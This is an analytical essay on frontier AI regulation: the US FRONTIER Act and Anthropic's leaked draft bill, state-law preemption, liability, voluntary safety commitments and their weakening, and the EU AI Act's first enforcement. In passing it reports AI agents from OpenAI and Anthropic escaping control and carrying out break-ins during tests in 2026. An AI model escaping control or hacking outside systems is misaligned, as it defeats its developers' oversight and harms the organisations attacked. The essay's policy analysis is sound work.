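An auditor would check whether a company followed its own framework, while a verifier would check whether the framework was good enough, which is harder and more useful. Verifiers would see unredacted records and report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had warned about the problem and the company had ignored the advice.

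The bill defines a model as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test is looser than it sounds. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths and will almost certainly save 200 lives. A verifier who only multiplied probabilities by lives would count 100 expected deaths against 200 lives saved and pass the model. Most people would want to know much more before agreeing, such as whether a cheap safeguard could remove the risk.

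The 72-hour reporting clock starts when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents will have none to report. The rule would not have brought the April break-ins by Anthropic's models to light sooner, because Anthropic did not know about them until July. The bill partly addresses this gap by requiring large developers to send Commerce a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally.

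The strongest clause would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident would have to involve a model helping with a weapon, acting on its own in ways such as hacking or theft, or escaping control.

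The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem, but immediately if there was no time. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, but at this stage courts could intervene only on constitutional claims. The secretary could then issue a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew it only with fresh findings. A court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the case.

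Forty-five days is a long time to trust this or any administration to act without a judge. But the bill would also limit officials' power by making these orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls on that ground, though they could still use them for other reasons.

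Breaking the reporting or verification rules would cost up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a violation that lasted a year, which the biggest labs could pay. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who did so wilfully could also go to prison for up to ten years, and the prospect of prison is more likely to worry an executive than the fines.

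If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the first verification report might not arrive until the middle of 2029. Commerce would have until late December 2027 to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier, who would have up to six months to report. These delays would not apply to the emergency power.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

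The leaked draft uses almost the same threshold of harm as the FRONTIER Act, but it counts only harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. The two bills differ mainly in who decides whether to suspend a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

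The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

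The FRONTIER Act would halt a model before the dispute goes to court, while the leaked draft would let it keep running until the government wins. This difference matters most for a model that anyone can download, because a ruling a week after its release would do very little. A judge deciding without deference would also have to settle a technical dispute in which the developer knows far more about the model than the government.

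After its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic has a better reason than most companies to want a judge involved. Hashim reads the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government, and quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz making much the same point. In June Amodei had asked for safeguards against political favouritism, and a court hearing is one. A compromise might let the secretary stop a model for a week or two but require a judge's approval to keep it stopped for longer.

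The self-certified evaluators are harder to defend. Under the June framework, the government would have authorised and inspected private testers. The leaked draft would only require them to register, and labs could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could not set standards for them later, so only Congress could fix the problem. Despite what the spokesperson said, the draft is clearly weaker on this point than what Anthropic had asked for four months earlier.

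Hashim also says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including better provisions on company security and ways of handling models that escape or automate AI research. But the criticism put Anthropic on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

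### A wait before the next model

Amodei's November outline goes well beyond the leaked draft. One principle is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a much stronger model, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Unlike the June order's 30-day review, this wait would apply inside the lab, where a model can speed up research even if no one outside has used it.

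The effect of the wait depends on how quickly a lab develops new models. If a lab's best model could build its successor in 30 days, the lab could go through about twelve generations a year without a wait, about four with a 60-day wait, and three with a 90-day wait. If each generation took nine months, a 90-day wait would stretch that to a year at most, and to less if the lab kept working with its older models in the meantime. So the rule would slow a lab fairly little while progress is gradual, and a great deal if AI research began to accelerate rapidly, which is when people would most need time to test what they had built.

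Under the wait, nobody would have to prove that the model was dangerous, so uncertainty would favour caution. The leaked draft favours the developer when the evidence is unclear, because the government has to show a court that a catastrophe is imminent. That standard suits a model that is about to help someone attack a power grid, but it suits recursive self-improvement badly, because each generation might look harmless by itself and no single step would ever show that a catastrophe was imminent.

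A lab could avoid the wait by training a series of models, none of them "much stronger" than the one before, unless the law measured the total gain since the last wait. Someone would also have to check which model the lab's researchers were using, which is one reason to want evaluators inside the company. Amodei still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, and the proposal would only slow the fastest part of the race.

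### Preemption: one national rule, or a minimum

The state laws at stake are mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with Illinois's SB 315. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists all three as targets of the FRONTIER Act. They are transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. As signed in 2025, California's law gave developers 15 days to report most incidents and New York's gave them 72 hours, so the federal deadline would be shorter than California's and the same as New York's.

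The bill would stop states from requiring developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and set rules for their own use of AI. State attorneys general could request the federal reports, and those who did could sue for penalties or an injunction, but their cases would pause if the Justice Department sued over the same violation.

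The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks for one light national standard instead of "fifty discordant ones", arguing that AI development is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy. The Cato Institute also supports a single standard because it thinks a patchwork of state laws would reduce competition and the variety of AI tools, but it worries that verifiers under the Obernolte–Trahan legislation might push developers into restricting lawful speech.

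The patchwork of state laws is not much of a problem yet. Three similar transparency laws are only a nuisance to a company with billions in revenue, and Anthropic supported all three. The better argument for a federal law is that states might go further. If California required a licence before release, developers would probably follow its requirement everywhere, and Californian legislators would in effect be setting the rule for the whole country.

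The first argument for a federal minimum is speed, since states acted while Congress did not and the technology changes every few months. Amodei wrote that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees, and would accept preemption on subjects such as deepfakes and child safety but not on frontier risks, which is roughly the reverse of what both bills do.

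Anthropic has changed its position on whether federal law should override state AI rules. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as strict. The October draft would have overridden those rules and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this restriction probably made a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. By November, Amodei again favored a federal minimum.

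Whether preemption is a fair trade depends on what replaces the state laws and whether anyone can update it. The FRONTIER Act would be easier to update than the leaked draft, because Commerce could revise its requirements. But the ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. Until then, California might be unable to enforce its own framework requirement, and the federal one would not yet bind. Congress could easily fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

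A federal law could also limit how long it overrides state laws. The June discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have overridden them for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill sets no end date for the override. A three-year limit would give companies a period of certainty and force Congress to revisit rules that will probably be out of date by then.

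### Liability: should compliance be a shield?

If a model helps someone cause a disaster, the victims may sue the developer. A developer that had passed every required test might reasonably object to paying damages.

A liability shield would reward companies for complying and make their costs easier to predict. It would also stop juries from deciding, years later, that a developer should have run a test nobody had thought of. American law provides this kind of protection in some cases but not others. Federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits over its design, while approval of a brand-name drug's label usually doesn't protect the manufacturer from a claim that the warning was inadequate.

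AI looks more like a case for the second approach. Device regulators review a finished product against fairly settled science, but there is no settled way to test a frontier model, and a developer will often know about a danger before the rules cover it. If compliance were a complete defence, that developer would have less reason to act on what it knew. In his November essay, Amodei rejects a liability shield and argues that companies should answer for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Courts can still treat compliance as evidence that a company was careful, which helps the company without deciding the case.

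Lawsuits alone would not be enough either. A developer can't pay more in damages than the company is worth, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability for a similar reason, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability "cannot do the job on its own".

The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers, but not developers, protection from lawsuits. Victims could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would take the job, since one missed danger could bankrupt a small testing firm. But the immunity is so broad that verifiers' main reason to be thorough would be the threat of losing their licence.

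The White House wants a narrower protection for developers. Its March framework would prevent states from penalising them for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models. That would cover many of the worst cases, such as a criminal who uses a model to make a weapon. In September, Senate negotiators instead proposed new obligations for developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and preempted state AI laws.

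### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party. The House sent it to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after that. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. LawAI called the earlier draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but noted that Obernolte and Trahan were fairly junior and did not appear to have their party leaders' support. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan joined after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do.

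Supporters in the Senate first tried to pass bills by unanimous consent, which is immediate but which any one senator can block by objecting. In September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this with his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, and failed (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, a Republican objection also stopped Mark Warner's bill on mandatory safety reviews. Warner promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Neither failure shows how many senators would have voted yes, because there was no roll call.

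Other senators had bills but no date for a vote. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to take up theirs, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The most serious Senate effort was a negotiation between Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It had stalled by the end of September. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

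Anthropic may have contributed to a delay. Sources told Punchbowl, a news outlet, that Cruz, Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune, were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with the company put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic reportedly wanted compulsory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving Commerce a continuing power to block models. The sources are anonymous and may have had their own reasons to blame the company, but their account fits the leaked draft well. If it is true, the lab asking most loudly for a law helped delay one because it objected to the power that would make the law enforceable.

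### The votes in 2027

Democrats will control the new Congress, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Trahan will be in the majority, which should help a new version of the FRONTIER Act. Passing a bill will be harder in the Senate, where ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so Democrats will need Republican votes. Overriding a presidential veto would take two thirds of the votes in each house.

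Federal preemption of state AI laws is the obvious thing to trade. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws without replacing them. Republicans who want a national rule will probably have to accept real federal duties, and Democrats who want those duties will have to give up some state laws. The White House can also challenge state laws in court under Trump's December 2025 executive order. Axios' *AI+ Government* expected California's and New York's frontier laws to be the first targets, but Republican state lawmakers were resisting too, so the parties are not cleanly divided on preemption.

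Safety groups could improve a deal or make it harder to reach. In June one group complained that the Obernolte–Trahan draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported. By October critics of Anthropic were faulting its draft for falling short of the FRONTIER Act. Hashim now argues that the summer's incidents justify a stronger bill than either. That may be right, but a stronger bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate.

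Public unease about AI makes it somewhat safer politically for members of Congress to support a binding law. In October AP-NORC, a polling partnership, reported that most adults think AI is developing too fast. But senators can't learn from such a poll whether voters want a judge or a cabinet secretary to decide when a model is too dangerous, and few voters have probably thought about it.

Trump's own remarks on AI risk and regulation have varied. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Early in November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

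His advisers have been more consistent. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy". Axios reported in December that Sacks had again alleged regulatory capture, this time against Amodei's November plan. Between the two attacks, Anthropic circulated a bill that would have overridden much of that state regulation, so concessions on preemption may not be enough to win Sacks over.

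The March framework is probably a better guide to what Trump would sign. The FRONTIER Act would give the White House the preemption it requested in the framework, at least on frontier safety. But the bill would also create an under secretary for AI security with the power to write regulations, and the framework opposes any new federal rulemaking body. The bill's sponsors can say this official would work within the existing Commerce Department, and that the commerce secretary, whom the president appoints, would make the final decision to stop a model. Trump would have to decide whether getting rid of California's law was worth accepting a federal regulator.

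## Whether companies keep their safety promises, and what changes when a law stands behind them

Until Congress acts, most of the labs' safety obligations to the American public are their own promises. The labs made promises to governments well before the September accord, and researchers have checked how well companies kept those earlier ones.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to Biden's White House, which published them as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can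 run the model. They also promised to help outsiders report flaws, mark AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and the White House announced in July 2024 that Apple had joined.

It would have been hard to catch a company breaking some of these promises. The companies committed, for example, to "empowering trust and safety teams", but a company that halved its safety team could reply that the remaining staff had more authority than before. The July text also applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others already released, so a company could release a slightly weaker model untested without breaking its promise. The September text compared a new model with the company's own best one, which closed part of that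 gap. Neither text set up a way to check what the companies had done.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

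The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for eleven of the 16. Weight security matters because someone who stole a hacking model could remove its safeguards. But the low score is better evidence that outsiders can't check this promise than that companies broke it. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. Some of the eleven also train few models of their own.

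Some of the high scores are generous too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those without models that generate either passed automatically. Meta got its child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have done so anyway to sell them. A more informative result is that only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Those agreements specified what to share and with whom, while the original promise specified neither.

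Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as proof that they were kept, and that companies publish a report on their progress, for example after six months. The December deadlines under the accord partly follow the first recommendation, since it is easy to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but they mostly leave out progress reports.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

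Sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, in an agreement with the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework describing which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. If a company could not keep a risk below its own threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

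It is easy to check whether a company has published a frontier safety framework, and twelve of the 20 have, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Six published nothing: Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. The total was still twelve in September 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026).

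So 60% of the signatories, including all the leading American labs, kept the easiest part of the promise, which was to publish a framework. In February 2025, when the frameworks were due, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, judged that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is strict for such a young industry, but immature science doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a company that adopted the best practices already in use at its rivals would have scored 54%.

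Many of the frameworks leave the important decisions open. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and several did not make clear who had the final say. Outsiders cannot predict from such wording what a company will do, so they can't easily accuse it of breaking its framework. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because no standard audit exists.

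Companies can also rewrite their safety promises. Zhu tracked 710 individual commitments across successive versions of the frameworks that developers had revised. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the important changes under a strict reading and 30% under a lenient one. These accounts omitted 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

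These figures need some caution because an AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the documents independently. The count also gives the loss of a minor reporting duty the same weight as the loss of a promise to stop. Still, the gap between weakenings and strengthenings appeared in seven of the eight pairs of documents where Zhu could compare them, so one company alone can't explain it.

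California and the EU have since given these documents legal force. Large developers in California must publish a framework, explain any material change within 30 days, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company with a vague framework has little to violate. To meet its legal duties, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its better-known voluntary policy. According to Zhu, the company lists the changes between four versions of the compliance document but has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't check the list against them.

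### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied safeguards to what a model could do. For example, Anthropic had to have matching protections in place before a model became able to give serious help with biological weapons, and it committed to pause if it could not build them in time. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. The release came on the same day as the Pentagon's ultimatum, although Anthropic's explanation does not connect the two.

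The main reason is competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

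In a post accompanying the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. The company had expected to know when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but the tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. By the time a slower laboratory trial finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, and they mostly had not. Finally, some of the protections it would eventually need were more than any single company could achieve alone. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that security able to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

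These difficulties are real, and a regulator would also face the problem of ambiguous tests. But Anthropic already knew about its competitors in 2023, and the argument that a lone pause helps the least careful developer was just as strong then. It is a better reason for never making the promise than for dropping it just as it might become hard to keep.

The promise to pause also had an exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, a footnote in the original policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers believed the pause was unconditional, and Anthropic did not correct them.

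Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. It now recommends stronger measures, including much tighter security, but will adopt them only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. In place of the pause, it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts review a report only in certain circumstances, which did not apply to any of its models in February.

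Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. But under the new policy, the company sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release anyway would also get much less attention than a pause, which would have been a costly signal that something was wrong.

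Anthropic changed its policy before the condition for a pause arose, so strictly speaking it did not break its word, though Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought it had. But if a company can rewrite a promise whenever the promise is about to bind, outsiders learn what the company intends today and not much about what it will do in a crisis. Anthropic has kept revising the policy since February, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a version 3.4.

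Anthropic accepts that if a pause is unsafe only because rivals would not join in, a rule that binds those rivals removes the objection. Williams and Freund argued in the spring that the company should therefore push harder for regulation. In June, Amodei asked for compulsory testing, but the bill Anthropic circulated that autumn was weaker than what he had asked for.

### The statement against Anthropic

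Anthropic's dropped commitment drew criticism on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading publicly. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and "quietly" weakening its pledges.

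Its signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). People who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up presumably disagree about what a safe company would do, so the list shows widespread distrust of Anthropic more than agreement on a remedy.

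It is only partly fair to say that Anthropic changed its policy quietly. The company announced and explained the February change in a long public post. It also usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every change to the policy, which few competitors do. But its list of versions has no marked-up copy for 3.0, the revision that removed the pause, though it has them for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. Version 3.0 also dropped the policy's references to cyber operations without explaining why, six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

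Anthropic does better than most companies in the studies of safety promises. Its framework scored highest of the twelve, at 34%, and only OpenAI scored higher on the White House commitments. The statement singles out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safety company, and does not criticize its rivals' weaker frameworks. It is reasonable to conclude that Anthropic is more careful than most of its competitors and that 34% is still a poor score.

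### Chemicals and nuclear power

AI companies have been making these promises for only three years. Other dangerous industries have tried self-regulation for much longer. Two of them did so in response to a disaster, with very different results.

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared for their reputation and expected harsh new laws. In 1988 the main American trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of principles and management practices for reducing pollution and accidents. For its first decade or so the programme had no independent inspections and no real punishment for members that ignored it.

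In their 2000 paper *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox used federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with chemical companies outside the programme, adjusting for each plant's products and size. Members tended to be dirtier than other companies in their line of business, and they cleaned up more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without sanctions, a programme like this attracts companies that want a good reputation but don't intend to do much of the work.

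The comparison is limited because companies chose whether to belong, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the records do not show. It also measured pollution, while the fear of another Bhopal was mainly a fear of accidents. The industry evidently saw a weakness too, because it began to require independent certification in the 2000s.

Nobody can repeat this test on frontier AI. King and Lenox could compare members with similar non-members, but all the leading American labs have made some version of these promises, and the companies that haven't are mostly smaller or foreign. Unlike Responsible Care, the White House commitments do not seem to have mainly attracted the worst performers, since the early signatories scored better than the later ones. But the accord, like the early Responsible Care programme, has no sanctions.

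American nuclear operators went further after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. By the end of that year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced staff, many from other companies, to inspect each plant and how people run the reactor. The institute grades the plant and keeps the report confidential, but tells the industry's chief executives how every plant did. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

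The operators accepted this because another accident anywhere could have closed all of them. But they also answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses every reactor and can shut it down. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, shows how much the institute needed that power. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing account of its management, and the top executives soon left.

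AI labs have some stake in each other's safety, because one lab's failure can affect them all. After two companies' agents escaped, the whole industry, including labs that had reported nothing, faced subpoenas, a presidential task force and demands for new laws. An inspection team from rival labs would also know what to look for, unlike most auditors.

Unlike AI companies, nuclear utilities mostly had local monopolies in the 1980s, so a visitor from another utility could not take away a plant's customers, and sharing methods carried little risk. OpenAI would be letting competitors see its most valuable secrets. The nuclear inspectors also had decades of experience, much of it from the US Navy, with a fairly stable technology, while a lab's models change every few months. AI companies could copy the inspections but use neutral experts instead of rivals. They can't create an equivalent of the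 commission themselves, and the accord does not create one.

### How Europe negotiated its code

The EU has tried to combine the two approaches by letting companies help write detailed rules under a law that already binds them. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The AI Act states these duties briefly and leaves the detail to a code of practice.

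The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, which ran from September 2024 to July 2025. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the international safety report. Close to a thousand participants from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups could comment on three drafts. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

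Companies lobbied over what the rules would require and when they would apply. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft code's requirements unworkable, and Google's Kent Walker objected to its provisions on copyright and on outside testing of models. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the Act's main duties. The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, complained that the model developers had their own workshops with the people drafting the code.

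The text did soften during drafting. The third draft moved some risks, such as large-scale discrimination, from a compulsory list to an optional one. The final safety chapter requires companies to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. That list is still broader than the one in the June order. The chapter also keeps outside evaluation, but a company can skip it if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Because so many participants were involved, it is hard to say how much of the softening was due to the companies.

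The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The table shows the main developers' positions in August 2025, when the Commission published its list of signatories, alongside the scores from Wang and colleagues.

| Company | Score on the 2023 White House commitments | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Signed |
| Anthropic | 80% | Signed |
| Google | 77% | Signed |
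| Microsoft | 73% | Signed |
| Amazon | 67% | Signed |
| Meta | 67% | Refused |
| xAI | Did not sign the commitments | Signed only the safety and security chapter |

Kaplan said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but thought other parts would harm innovation. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Mistral also signed, although it had asked for a delay and had never published the framework it promised in Seoul. The code requires Mistral to give the AI Office a framework for any model in the most powerful group.

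A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. One that refuses, like Meta, must still comply and prove it some other way, so it gains less by refusing than it might seem. Unlike companies bargaining under the mere threat of a law, these companies could no longer avoid the duties, though they could influence what the duties meant in practice.

### The Commission's first cases

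The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is higher. A lab with $50 billion in sales could owe up to $1.5 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

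The Commission began with the summer's break-ins. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. This is a small example of what a statute adds, since journalists who found OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack incomplete in July could only ask again.

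On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not accused either company of breaking the law.

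The law may not cover these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's scope in October. A broad exemption has a sensible purpose, because a university laboratory should not need a compliance department to try out an idea.

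The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's case would probably be stronger if any of the models that escaped was already on sale in Europe.

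The break-ins happened between April and July, when the companies already had these duties but the Commission could not yet enforce them. OpenAI and Anthropic may also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for anything they did before August.

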